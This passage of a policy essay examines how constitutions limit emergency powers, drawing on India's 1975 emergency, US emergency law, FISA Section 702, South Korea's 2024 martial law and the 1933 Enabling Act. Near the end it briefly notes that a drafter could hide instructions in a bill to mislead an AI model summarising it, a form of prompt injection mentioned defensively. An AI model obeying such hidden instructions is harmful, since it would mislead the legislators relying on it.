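India's constitution used to allow an emergency in cases of war, external aggression or "internal disturbance". On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of malpractice in the 1971 election, annulled her victory and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her remain prime minister during her appeal, but without a vote in parliament. On 25 June the opposition leader Jayaprakash Narayan told a rally in Delhi that police and soldiers should not obey illegal orders. That night the president signed an emergency proclamation at Gandhi's request. She told her cabinet the next morning, after police had begun arresting opposition leaders and officials had cut power to Delhi's newspaper presses.

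Much of what followed had a legal form. Parliament approved the proclamation while some of its members were in jail. It amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing the declaration, and twice postponed the election due in early 1976. The Shah Commission, an inquiry set up by the next government, counted 34,988 people detained without trial under an internal security law and 75,818 arrested under defence rules. In 1976–77, officials with quotas to fill had more than eight million people sterilised, many under pressure.

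When detainees sought habeas corpus, nine high courts held that judges could at least check whether a detention complied with the statute that authorised it. On 28 April 1976, in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one. A presidential order had suspended the right to go to court to enforce the right to life and liberty. The majority held that no detainee could seek habeas corpus while the order lasted, even by showing that an official had acted unlawfully or in bad faith. During the hearing, the attorney general had accepted that if a policeman killed someone out of malice, the victim's family would have no remedy. Justice H. R. Khanna dissented, and the government passed him over for chief justice the following January.

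Gandhi called an election in January 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost it in March. The emergency ended within days. Parliament then passed the 44th Amendment in 1978, which rewrote nearly every part of the clause:

| | In 1975 | After the 44th Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic ground | Internal disturbance | Armed rebellion |
| Who must ask for it | In practice, the prime minister | The cabinet, in writing |
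| First vote | Within two months, by simple majority | Within one month, by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of all members in each house |
| Duration | Unlimited once approved | Six months, renewable by the same vote |
| Early end | When the government chose | Also by simple majority of the lower house, with a tenth of its members able to force a sitting |
| Right to life and liberty | Government could suspend its enforcement | Enforcement continues throughout |

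No Indian government has declared a national emergency since then. That is encouraging, though governments have had other tools, including preventive detention laws and the presidential orders used in Kashmir. The new voting rules probably would not have stopped Gandhi, whose party held about two-thirds of the lower house and whose cabinet approved the proclamation without dissent. The narrower ground for declaring an emergency and the protected right to life would probably have hindered her more, because neither depends on a vote in parliament. One clause of the amendment, which tightened the rules on preventive detention, takes effect only when the government issues a notice, and no government has done so. Drafters can avoid this problem by writing the starting date into the text.

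### Who declares, and which powers open

Parliament could keep the power to declare emergencies for itself. *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers* (Canaparo 2022), testimony from the conservative Heritage Foundation, recommends that Congress do so in most circumstances. But parliament may act too slowly or be unable to meet. Germany therefore has a standing Joint Committee of 48 members, 32 from the Bundestag and 16 from the Bundesrat, which can declare a state of defence if the Bundestag cannot assemble in time. Because a committee of 48 is easier to intimidate or mislead than a full parliament, it cannot amend the constitution, and any law it passes lapses no later than six months after the state of defence ends. Most countries instead let the executive declare an emergency first and require parliament to confirm it within days or weeks.

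An emergency declaration should make available only the powers that the crisis requires. A US declaration makes more than 130 statutory provisions available, and the president need only name the ones in use. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes some of them in Good Authority's *How Congress is pushing back against Trump's unprecedented use of emergency powers*. One lets the president take over or shut down wire communications, which might include the internet. Another lets the president freeze the American assets of anyone, including citizens, if that seems necessary to meet a foreign threat. In the first four decades of the National Emergencies Act, presidents left nearly 70 percent of the powers unused.

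Healy (2024) told a Senate committee that the president's self-restraint was the only check left on these powers. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 18* argues for cutting back the powers as well as improving the procedure. That case is stronger if AI staff could use powers that are now neglected, and repealing a power that nobody has needed in forty years would do little harm.

### How a deportation case reversed the American default

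The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. Congress had written this kind of provision, called a legislative veto, into many other statutes, including one on deportation. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the United States. The House of Representatives used its legislative veto to overturn that decision.

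In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not overturn an executive decision on its own. Congress can change someone's legal position only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling undid similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes. One was in the National Emergencies Act, which had let a majority of each house end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency the president wants to continue.

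With every member voting, two-thirds means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators. Affirmative renewal would put the burden on the other side:

| Rule | What ends the emergency | What keeps it alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 Act as written | A majority in both houses | Half the senators, or 218 representatives |
| Since *Chadha*, against a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 34 senators, or 146 representatives |
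| Affirmative renewal | A failed vote in either house, or no vote | A majority in both houses |

Trump declared an emergency in February 2019 to fund a border wall, after Congress had refused him the money he wanted. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and in March the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with 12 Republicans joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248 to 181 vote to override him fell 38 short. In September the Senate voted 54 to 41 and the House 236 to 174 to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override him failed. The emergency lasted until Biden ended it in January 2021. If the law had required Congress to renew the emergency, the support of 41 senators in March 2019 would not have been enough to continue it.

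Whether an emergency continues or lapses without a vote also determines who gains from delay. The Act gives each house a timetable for voting on a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day for certain tariff emergencies, so the deadline for a vote never came. If the emergency powers had lapsed unless Congress voted to renew them, blocking a vote would have ended them.

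Emergencies have accumulated under the present rule. Good Morning America listed 31 in force around the time of the border dispute (*Here's a list of the 31 national emergencies*). Bauer and Goldsmith counted 43 in October 2024, and the Brennan Center counted 51 on 5 November 2026. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. The total exaggerates the danger somewhat, since most of these declarations support foreign sanctions that few members of Congress oppose. But routine renewal makes it easier for a more dangerous declaration to pass unnoticed.

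### Bills that would make emergencies lapse

Two bills would have put the burden back on those who want an emergency to continue. In September 2024 a House committee unanimously approved the ARTICLE ONE Act, and a Senate committee approved the nearly identical REPUBLIC Act by 13 to 1. Under either bill, the president could still declare an emergency alone, but it would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it by an expedited vote. Congress would then have to renew its approval every year. The ARTICLE ONE Act made an exception to the 30-day limit if Congress was unable to convene. Without the expedited procedure, 41 senators could filibuster the approval and so end an emergency that most members thought necessary. Congress enacted neither bill before its term ended in January 2025.

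Both bills exempt the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions law that presidents use most often. Bauer and Goldsmith argue that no bill would pass without this exemption, because Congress would struggle to vote on dozens of sanctions programmes every year and the White House would resist a bill that required those votes. But the exemption would leave most emergencies now in force untouched, along with the power to freeze Americans' assets. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed in 2022 to let sanctions declarations last 90 days and then require yearly approval. Congress could limit the workload by renewing uncontroversial programmes in one vote, provided that a small group of members could pull out any programme for separate debate.

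Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, argues that presidents have tried to turn emergency powers into blank checks. According to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin and Braver would let a declaration last only 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and would require new legislation for anything longer. For sanctions, the limit would be 30 or 60 days. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the sanctions law does not authorise tariffs, but left the president's other powers under that law unchanged.

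Cato's limit for ordinary emergencies is 20 days, while the Brennan Center prefers 30. The difference probably matters less than how often legislators must renew the emergency. Legislators voting two weeks after an attack will nearly always say yes, as British MPs did in 1974. They can judge better after several months, when they know more about the threat and how officials have used the powers. If so, the bills' one-year renewal is too long, and India's six months or Germany's three for COVID would be better. Somin's demand for new legislation would also let Congress rewrite the powers instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

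Manne and Weinberger (2020) argue for rehabilitating the legislative veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*, so that a bare majority of Congress could again end an emergency. The Court would probably have to narrow *Chadha* first, whereas a statute can impose affirmative renewal now. The president can veto such a statute, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote to recover powers it gave away by majority vote. A bill that took effect after the next presidential election would be easier for both parties to support, since neither would know whose president it was restraining.

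### Rising supermajorities

Affirmative renewal does little when the governing party can always supply a majority. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), proposed that the vote needed to continue an emergency should rise with time. The president could act alone for a week, or two if Congress was not in session. After that, Congress would have to vote every two months:

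| Period | Share needed | Representatives | Senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two-month extension | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| Second | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| Third | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| Each later extension | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

Under Ackerman's scheme, 21 senators could end the emergency about six months after the first vote. To continue it, a government would have to persuade much of the opposition that the danger was real, which it could not do while jailing opposition members. Everyone would know from the start that the powers were likely to end soon. The scheme also gave opposition members a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that they would know what they were voting on. Ackerman was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had terrorism in mind.

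South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months by a majority of its members, and every later extension needs 60 percent. For COVID-19, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without these votes. It stayed in force from March 2020 until April 2022.

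That experience points to the most serious weakness in Ackerman's plan. If extending an emergency into a seventh month requires an 80 percent vote but passing a permanent statute requires only a simple majority, a government has an incentive to make its emergency powers permanent, as France did in 2017. Ackerman intended his plan as a statute, which a later Congress could repeal by simple majority. Only a constitution could require the same supermajority for making the powers permanent as for extending the emergency.

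During a long and real emergency, holdouts making up a fifth of either house could also demand unrelated favours for their votes, or let necessary powers lapse to embarrass the president. Other critics thought the scheme gave the government too much power. Ackerman would have allowed the detention of suspects without ordinary evidence for about 45 days. Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), and David Cole, in *The Priority of Morality* (2004), objected to making such detention a regular part of the law. A supermajority rule also offers little protection to a minority that nearly every voter fears. It cannot restrain a government with a landslide majority, such as 57 of El Salvador's 60 deputies (95 percent).

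Even so, the rising threshold would help in the many legislatures where the governing party has more than half the seats but less than 60 percent. A drafter worried about holdouts could cap the threshold at 60 or 67 percent and keep most of the benefit.

### A sunset clause in practice

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) shows how an activity can continue after the sunset date in the law that authorizes it. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008, gave it an end date, and renewed it several times. It let intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected Americans' messages to and from those targets. A special court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time.

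The Senate failed to renew Section 702 of FISA in June 2026, when seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat a procedural vote, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that many Democrats had turned against the extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive*, which recommends sunsets of four to five years in crisis legislation, suggests that a failure to renew may reflect disagreement about whether the crisis continues. Here it also reflected distrust of the person who would hold the power. It is sensible for legislators to consider this, but a permanent law gives them no occasion to vote on it.

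Section 702 ceased to be law on 12 June, but collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until it expires. The court had reportedly given the government a one-year authorisation in March, and Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The clause therefore extended the power by nine months. If the court had renewed its approval the day before the sunset, the extension could have been nearly a year.

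Companies cannot easily refuse to cooperate in the meantime, because the surveillance court keeps its authority over existing directives and can hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. In a similar case in 2008, the government wanted to enforce an order issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired, and the court ruled that the order was still binding.

Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies list the targets they might lose and find other ways to watch them. They added that, "if necessary", the agencies should draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. After a lapse, the government is legally supposed to go back to seeking individual court orders for most such targets. But a sunset achieves little if the president can replace the expired statute with an executive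 order. Drafters can state that the statute is the only lawful basis for the activity, but FISA already had such a clause when George W. Bush's administration began warrantless surveillance outside it after September 2001.

The lapse has still given opponents some bargaining power. Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the newly elected Democratic majorities take over in January. Representative Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter of the programme, expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden and other critics refuse to renew the programme without major reforms, including a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. As of 18 November, it was still unsettled whether the defence bill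 would include the renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary dated 4 December.

A transition clause is useful because agencies should not have to abandon an investigation the moment emergency powers expire. But the clause should set its own final date, perhaps 60 days after the sunset, even if an earlier order would run longer, and it should forbid new authorisations that run past that date. Legislators should vote on renewing emergency powers separately from other measures, so that those who oppose renewal do not have to vote against soldiers' pay.

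### What an emergency leaves behind

When officials lose the power to collect information, they still hold what they have already collected. Under the procedures for Section 702, agencies can generally keep unreviewed messages for up to five years. An emergency statute can instead make deletion the default. South Africa's COVID tracing rules required officials to remove identifying details from the database within six weeks of the end of the state of disaster, destroy any records they had not anonymised, and report these steps to a retired judge.

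Deleting records immediately can hurt the people whom officials have wronged. A former detainee may need the file to prove that an arrest had no basis, and an inquiry may need records of who gave the orders. The better rule is to take such records away from police and ministers and give them to a court or an independent archive, which can release them for lawsuits and investigations. Detention orders and watch lists should lapse, so that officials have to justify each remaining case under ordinary law.

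Rules that require emergency data to be deleted seldom mention the AI models trained on it. Suppose that during an emergency the police train a model on everyone's travel records to predict who will attend a banned protest. Training encodes patterns from the records in millions or billions of numerical settings inside the model. Deleting the records does not change those settings, so the police can still use the model to score people on how likely they are to protest. Researchers have methods for removing the influence of particular data from a model, but these do not reliably remove every trace. The surest remedy is to delete the model and return to a copy that was not trained on the emergency data.

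In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures. To make it possible to delete government models trained on emergency data, the statute should require officials, from the start of the emergency, to store that data separately, record every model trained on it, and keep a version of each model from before that training. The duty to delete should extend to contractors' copies and to later models trained on the first one's output. Otherwise an agency could transfer what the old model had learned to a new one before deleting the old one.

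### Can rules bind a real emergency?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought it was a mistake to try to write rules for emergencies. *Political Theology* (1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued that legal rules presuppose a normal situation, and that nobody can list in advance every danger to a state or every measure needed to save it. A constitution can at most specify who will act. He concluded that whoever decides that an emergency exists, and what to do about it, stands above the rules. Schmitt defended the broad use of Article 48 in the last years of the Weimar Republic and joined the Nazi party in 1933.

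Schmitt's politics do not refute his argument, which starts from a partly true premise. The drafters of 1976 could not have described a pandemic in 2020 or an AI-enabled cyberattack. But many of the rules discussed here, such as a vote after 30 days or a ban on dissolving parliament, work the same way whatever the threat is. A leader can defy these rules, but everyone can see the defiance. Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound* (2010) revived a milder form of Schmitt's view, arguing that politics and public opinion restrain modern presidents far more than law does. Clear rules help public opinion restrain presidents, because people who disagree about the danger can still agree that a deadline has passed. South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. In December 2024, 190 of the 300 members did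 so within hours of a declaration, and the president lifted martial law the same morning.

Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), accepts that some crises may require officials to break the law, but opposes changing the law to permit this. Officials who think they must break the law should do so, admit it openly and submit to public judgement. The public can then ratify the act, through a pardon, an indemnity law or re-election, or punish it through the courts or at the polls. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he raised troops without authority and asked Congress to approve afterwards. Gross's model keeps emergency measures out of ordinary law, where later governments could use them as precedents, and the risk of prison will make officials hesitate before acting.

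Critics such as David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), reply that this invites officials to step outside the law altogether. Voters who felt safer after mass arrests may gladly ratify them. Officials can also keep their acts secret, so that nobody can judge them. In the United States, the threat of punishment has also weakened. The president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that former presidents have immunity from prosecution for many official acts.

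AI agents make Gross's model harder to apply, because the threat of prison does not deter an obedient agent. Law-following AI would remove that danger, but it would also refuse the rare unlawful act that most people would later approve, such as breaking a privacy rule to find earthquake victims. The government would then need human officials willing to break the rule themselves and answer for it. Emergency laws can keep such cases rare by authorising ordinary rescue measures in advance, with short time limits.

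## Keeping parliament able to meet, understand and vote

Deadlines and renewal votes restrain a government only if members of parliament can get into the chamber, know what they are voting on and vote without fear of arrest. To keep working through a crisis, a legislature needs the right to convene itself, an executive that has no power to dissolve or suspend it, and immunity from detention for its members. The rules must also settle how to count members the government has detained, how to vote if the building is unusable, and how long members get to read a bill. South Korea had several of these protections in December 2024, and the vote to lift martial law still came close to failing.

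### South Korea, 3 and 4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. He declared martial law on television late one evening.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:48 | The army starts asking to fly helicopters through restricted airspace over Seoul, and the capital's defence command refuses |
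| 23:00 | Start of a decree that bans all activity by the Assembly and political parties |
| 23:04 | Police have closed the gates, and members begin climbing the fence |
| 23:31 | The defence command lets the helicopters through |
| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, where staff have piled furniture against the doors |
| 00:48 | The Speaker opens the sitting |
| About 00:50 | Yoon orders commanders to break into the chamber and drag members out |
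| 01:02 | 190 members vote to end martial law, with none against |
| 01:11 | Soldiers begin to leave |
| 04:30 | The cabinet ends martial law |

Members had reason to climb the fence into South Korea's National Assembly because they could legally end martial law by a vote. The president cannot dissolve the Assembly, and it was already in its regular session, so the Speaker, Woo Won-shik, could open a sitting without anyone's permission. Ending martial law required 151 votes, a majority of all 300 members, and the president had no veto. The law also barred the arrest of members unless police caught them committing a crime. Members shouted at Woo to call the vote at once, but he waited for the written motion so that nobody could later challenge the result on procedural grounds.

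Parliament had time to use these rules because some officials and officers refused to cooperate. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the Constitutional Court's 2025 judgment removing Yoon, describes six calls from Yoon to the national police chief, who then ordered a complete blockade. Yoon told the special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, that the Assembly seemed to lack a quorum and that soldiers should "drag out all the people in there", but Kwak kept them out of the chamber. A deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help arrest politicians. The defence command held up the helicopters for 43 minutes because nobody would explain the flights. Soldiers entered the building only 26 minutes before the vote, so that delay alone may have decided the outcome. The court credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their duties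 passively.

Of the 190 members, 172 belonged to the opposition, enough to pass the motion alone. Only 18 of the 108 members from Yoon's party joined them. If his party had held a majority, the motion could not have passed without votes from some of its members.

### Trials, a new statute and a stalled amendment

A court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Yoon maintains that the decree was a legitimate use of presidential authority. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty and that a verdict is due on 26 January 2027. A separate seven-year sentence, mainly for using the presidential guards to obstruct investigators, became final in July. *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 another appeal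 court reduced his 30-year sentence for sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Such sentences may deter the next president, but only if that president expects to fail.

In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act. According to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025), soldiers and police may no longer enter the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, and nobody may obstruct its members. The Asia Business Daily's *Attempts to Trample the National Assembly with Military Boots* reports that the government must also send the Assembly the minutes of the cabinet meeting that declared martial law. The new rules give an officer at the gate a much simpler reason to refuse an order to enter, though they would not necessarily have stopped Yoon, who had already broken the older ones.

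A constitutional amendment would have changed more. Under the draft that Daily Maverick (2026) described, martial law would lapse unless the Assembly approved it within 48 hours, so troops could no longer prolong it by keeping members out of the chamber, as they can now. Yoon's former party, the People Power Party, boycotted the vote in May 2026. *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea* (Son, 2026) reports that only 178 members were present, short of the 191 needed to pass the amendment. The party called the package rushed and piecemeal, and objected to holding the referendum alongside local elections in June (*Constitutional revision drive stalls as PPP boycotts Assembly vote*, The Korea Times, 2026).

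The ruling party now wants a referendum in the first half of 2027. The same package might let presidents serve two four-year terms, and the opposition suspected that President Lee Jae Myung would benefit. The opposition has vowed to resist any amendment before Lee's term ends in 2030 (Son, 2026, *Ruling party revives push to revise constitution*), although he has ruled out a second term. In November the Speaker said that the Assembly would lead the revision and exclude a further term for Lee (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*). An amendment on martial law alone would probably have been harder to oppose.

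### Germany, March 1933

The Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. Because it changed the constitution, two-thirds of the Reichstag's 647 members had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. The Nazis and their nationalist allies had 340 seats after the election of 5 March. To reach two-thirds of the vote, they needed either the Catholic Centre Party's support or fewer opponents present.

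The Nazis got both the two-thirds attendance and the two-thirds majority they needed to pass the Enabling Act of 1933. By 23 March the police had arrested all 81 Communist members or driven them into hiding. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were in custody, in exile or otherwise absent. Police seized one of them, Julius Leber, on his way to the sitting. Armed Nazi paramilitaries lined the corridors of the opera house where the Reichstag met, while crowds outside chanted for the Act. Hitler promised the Centre Party that the government would respect the churches and the courts. The party's leader, Ludwig Kaas, expected a letter confirming this, but it never came.

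The government also feared a boycott. If the Social Democrats and the Centre had both stayed away, 372 members would have remained, fewer than the 432 required. So the Reichstag changed its rules that day to count anyone absent without a valid excuse as present. Its president, Hermann Göring, decided which excuses were valid. Otto Wels, the Social Democratic leader, gave the only speech against the bill. It went through all its stages in one sitting and passed by 444 votes to 94.

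The arrests weakened the Centre's bargaining position, although they did not change the result by themselves, because 444 votes would have been enough even with all 647 members voting. With every member present, the government would have needed 432 votes, and without the Centre's 72 it had only 372. With 538 present, it needed 359, so it could have won even if the whole Centre had voted no. The Act had a sunset clause for April 1937, but by then a one-party Reichstag was there to renew it.

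Germany's present constitution requires two-thirds of all members to amend it, so arresting opponents no longer lowers the number of votes a government needs. Drafters should apply the same rule to any vote that grants or extends emergency powers. For a vote to end those powers, a simple majority of the members who manage to attend would be safer, perhaps with a minimum attendance of a third. South Korea's rule required 151 votes, so Yoon could have blocked the vote by detaining 150 members, and a plan that South Korean military intelligence drew up in 2017 proposed arresting members for this purpose. Under a simple majority rule, a small group could end a justified emergency by mistake, but the government could ask the full chamber to declare it again.

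Parliamentary immunity also needs protection, because a majority can remove it. In May 2016 Turkey's parliament lifted the immunity of 138 members who were under investigation, many of them from a pro-Kurdish party, and police jailed that party's leaders in November. But absolute immunity would also protect corrupt members. One compromise would let prosecutors bring charges but forbid detention before conviction unless a court and a cross-party committee both agree. A detained member could still vote by proxy.

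### Closing the doors lawfully

A government may be able to stop parliament from acting without using soldiers, by suspending it. In Britain the monarch prorogues Parliament on the prime minister's advice. This ends the session, and neither house can sit, so members cannot debate, pass laws or question ministers in committees. A prorogation usually lasts a few days, but in August 2019 Boris Johnson advised one of five weeks, shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union on 31 October.

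On 24 September all eleven Supreme Court justices who heard the case ruled the prorogation unlawful. They held that a prime minister may not stop Parliament from doing its constitutional work without a reasonable justification, and that the government had given none for a five-week prorogation. The prorogation had therefore never had legal effect, and both houses met the next day. The remedy worked, but it depended on an independent court and took two weeks, whereas Yoon's soldiers needed two hours.

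Parliament can meet sooner if its members can recall it themselves. A third of the Bundestag's members can force its president to convene it. In France, parliament sits automatically while the president uses the emergency powers in Article 16 of the constitution, and the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly during that time. In Britain, by contrast, the Speaker can recall the Commons from a recess only when ministers ask.

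Members may be free to meet but unable to travel. In March 2020 the European Parliament emailed ballots to members, who printed, signed and returned them. Remote voting would have helped the South Korean members whom police kept outside, but the executive may control the network, and nobody can see whether a member at home is voting under threat. AI can also now imitate a face and voice well enough that a video call is poor proof of identity. The Speaker, not a minister, should decide when remote voting begins. Members should receive physical security keys in advance and be able to check in public that their votes were recorded correctly.

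### Laws that parliament barely sees

Parliament can sit every day and still lose control of the law. Most modern statutes let ministers fill in the details by making rules with legal force. Some of this delegated legislation is unavoidable, because parliament has no time to set every speed limit or vaccine schedule. In Britain, many of these rules stand unless either house votes against them within 40 days, while more important ones need a vote in favour. Members can almost never amend either kind, so they must accept or reject the whole text.

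Parliament hardly ever rejects a statutory instrument. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, counted 17 rejections among about 170,000 instruments in the 65 years to 2015, or one in 10,000. The Commons last rejected one in 1979. These figures somewhat understate Parliament's influence, since most instruments are uncontroversial and ministers sometimes withdraw one that might be defeated. But they still show that a government with a majority is unlikely to lose the vote itself.

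In an emergency, parliament may not vote on a rule until long after it takes effect. England's first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, but the Commons didn't debate them until 4 May, after the government had amended them. Ministers had used a 1984 public health statute that let them make urgent rules before parliament approved them.

The United States has a similar problem. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel an agency's rule by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress cancelled one rule in the Act's first twenty years and then 16 in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of them from the previous administration. The procedure helps a new president undo a predecessor's rules but does much less to restrain the president in office.

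Delegated power is most dangerous when it lets ministers amend statutes. British lawyers call such provisions Henry VIII clauses, after the king who obtained a 1539 law giving royal proclamations the force of statute. The Enabling Act was the extreme case because it set no limit on subject. In 2006 the British government proposed letting ministers change almost any statute by order, in what critics called the Abolition of Parliament Bill. The final Act forbade changes of constitutional significance and let a committee of either house block an order unless the whole house overruled the committee. Drafters can go further by listing the statutes that ministers may amend, excluding those on elections, courts and detention, and cancelling any amendment that parliament has not approved within a few weeks.

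Governments can also put a bill through so fast that parliament's approval means little. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reached the House on 23 October, and the president signed it on 26 October. In December 2020 Congress passed a 5,593-page spending and pandemic relief bill on the day it received it, although reading the bill at two minutes a page would have taken 186 hours.

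### When text costs almost nothing

The first large flood of machine-made text in a parliament came from the opposition. In September 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli tried to block a constitutional reform with 82,730,460 amendments, which a computer program generated by making small changes to the wording. At a minute each, they would have taken 157 years to read. The Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, threw them out because examining them would have stopped all other work. That was reasonable, but it required giving the chair the power to discard amendments in bulk, which a chair loyal to the government could also use against serious ones.

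An executive is better placed to exploit easily generated text, because it controls much of the timetable and can turn its drafts into law. It could issue hundreds of regulations in a week, each with a plausible explanation, and place one important change among them. It could answer every committee question with a thousand pages. The scarcity of government lawyers used to limit how much it could draft. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, and that an official expected a draft within minutes. Britain's government has built a tool called Parlex that searches decades of debates to help officials anticipate how members will react to a policy. Hale found that Pentagon staff already use AI to write reports for Congress.

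AI can also help members read bills. A model can compare a bill with the statutes it would amend, follow every cross-reference and flag a new power of detention on page 900. Since 2022, the US House has had software that shows how a bill would change existing law, and in September 2025 it announced a trial of Microsoft's Copilot for up to 6,000 staff. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has used its own system, Ulysses, to sort bills and citizens' comments since 2018. Italy's Chamber introduced three AI tools in 2025, one of which helps members write amendments. Most other parliamentary uses are simpler, such as transcription and translation.

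The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* in December 2024. They advise parliaments to start with small, low-risk projects, keep people responsible for decisions, train members and staff, and protect sensitive data. This is sound advice for choosing software, but the guidelines are voluntary, and a parliament could follow them and still have much weaker AI than the ministers it supervises.

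Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that legislatures often lack both access to government AI and the capacity to supervise it. An American executive order gives parts of the executive access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have given Congress the same length of time to decide whether an emergency should continue. A simple remedy is to give the legislature access to any model on the day the executive gets it. Opposition members would need their own accounts, and parliament would need its own contract, so that ministers could not read members' questions or cut off the service.

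Members also need staff who can tell when an AI model is wrong. A drafter could hide instructions in a bill to mislead an AI model reading it, and a summary can omit an important clause, so staff should check important bills with models from different companies and read the key provisions themselves. Forethought proposes training, custom tools, technical fellows and the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 until 1995. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would mainly take money. The Democratic majorities arriving in January 2027 have a motive to fund it because they will be overseeing a Republican president. A majority from the president's own party might buy the same tools but choose not to use them to oversee him.

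### Time to read, and what it costs

Legislators would need reading periods even if AI could read bills perfectly, because they also need time to hear from police officers, doctors or the people a bill would affect, and to learn what their voters think. Several legislatures already require a reading period, and the strength of the requirement depends on who can waive it. The US House requires 72 hours between publication and a vote, but a simple majority can set the rule aside. New York's constitution requires three days unless the governor certifies that an immediate vote is necessary, which governors have done routinely. In 2016, California's voters chose a stricter rule, under which bills must be public for 72 hours unless the governor has declared an emergency and the house concerned votes by two-thirds to shorten the period.

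Delay can do harm. In March 2020 infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days, so delaying the first lockdown by 72 hours could have nearly doubled them. In March 1933, with every American bank closed, the House passed the Emergency Banking Act after about 40 minutes of debate, though most members had not seen the bill. Taking a week to read it carefully might have prolonged the panic. Deposits returned within weeks, and historians generally count the Act as a success.

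These cases justify letting the government act before parliament has finished reading a bill, but not making the result permanent. The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and investigators kept their ordinary powers in the meantime, so three more days for reading would have done little harm. A better arrangement gives ministers narrow standing powers for the first few days and requires parliament to meet at once. If parliament then passes a bill without the usual reading time, that law should expire after perhaps 90 days unless members pass it again at the normal pace. A government should need the votes of two-thirds of all members to waive the reading period, because a majority that can waive it alone will do so whenever a bill is embarrassing.

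## Choosing which rights to protect and how courts can enforce them

Parliamentary procedure does little to protect people whom most members and most voters are content to see locked up. These people need rights that a majority cannot override, and judges who will enforce those rights in time to help them. A drafter has to decide which rights the government may never restrict, even in an emergency, and then address the practical obstacles that keep courts from protecting the rest.

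### What an emergency may not suspend

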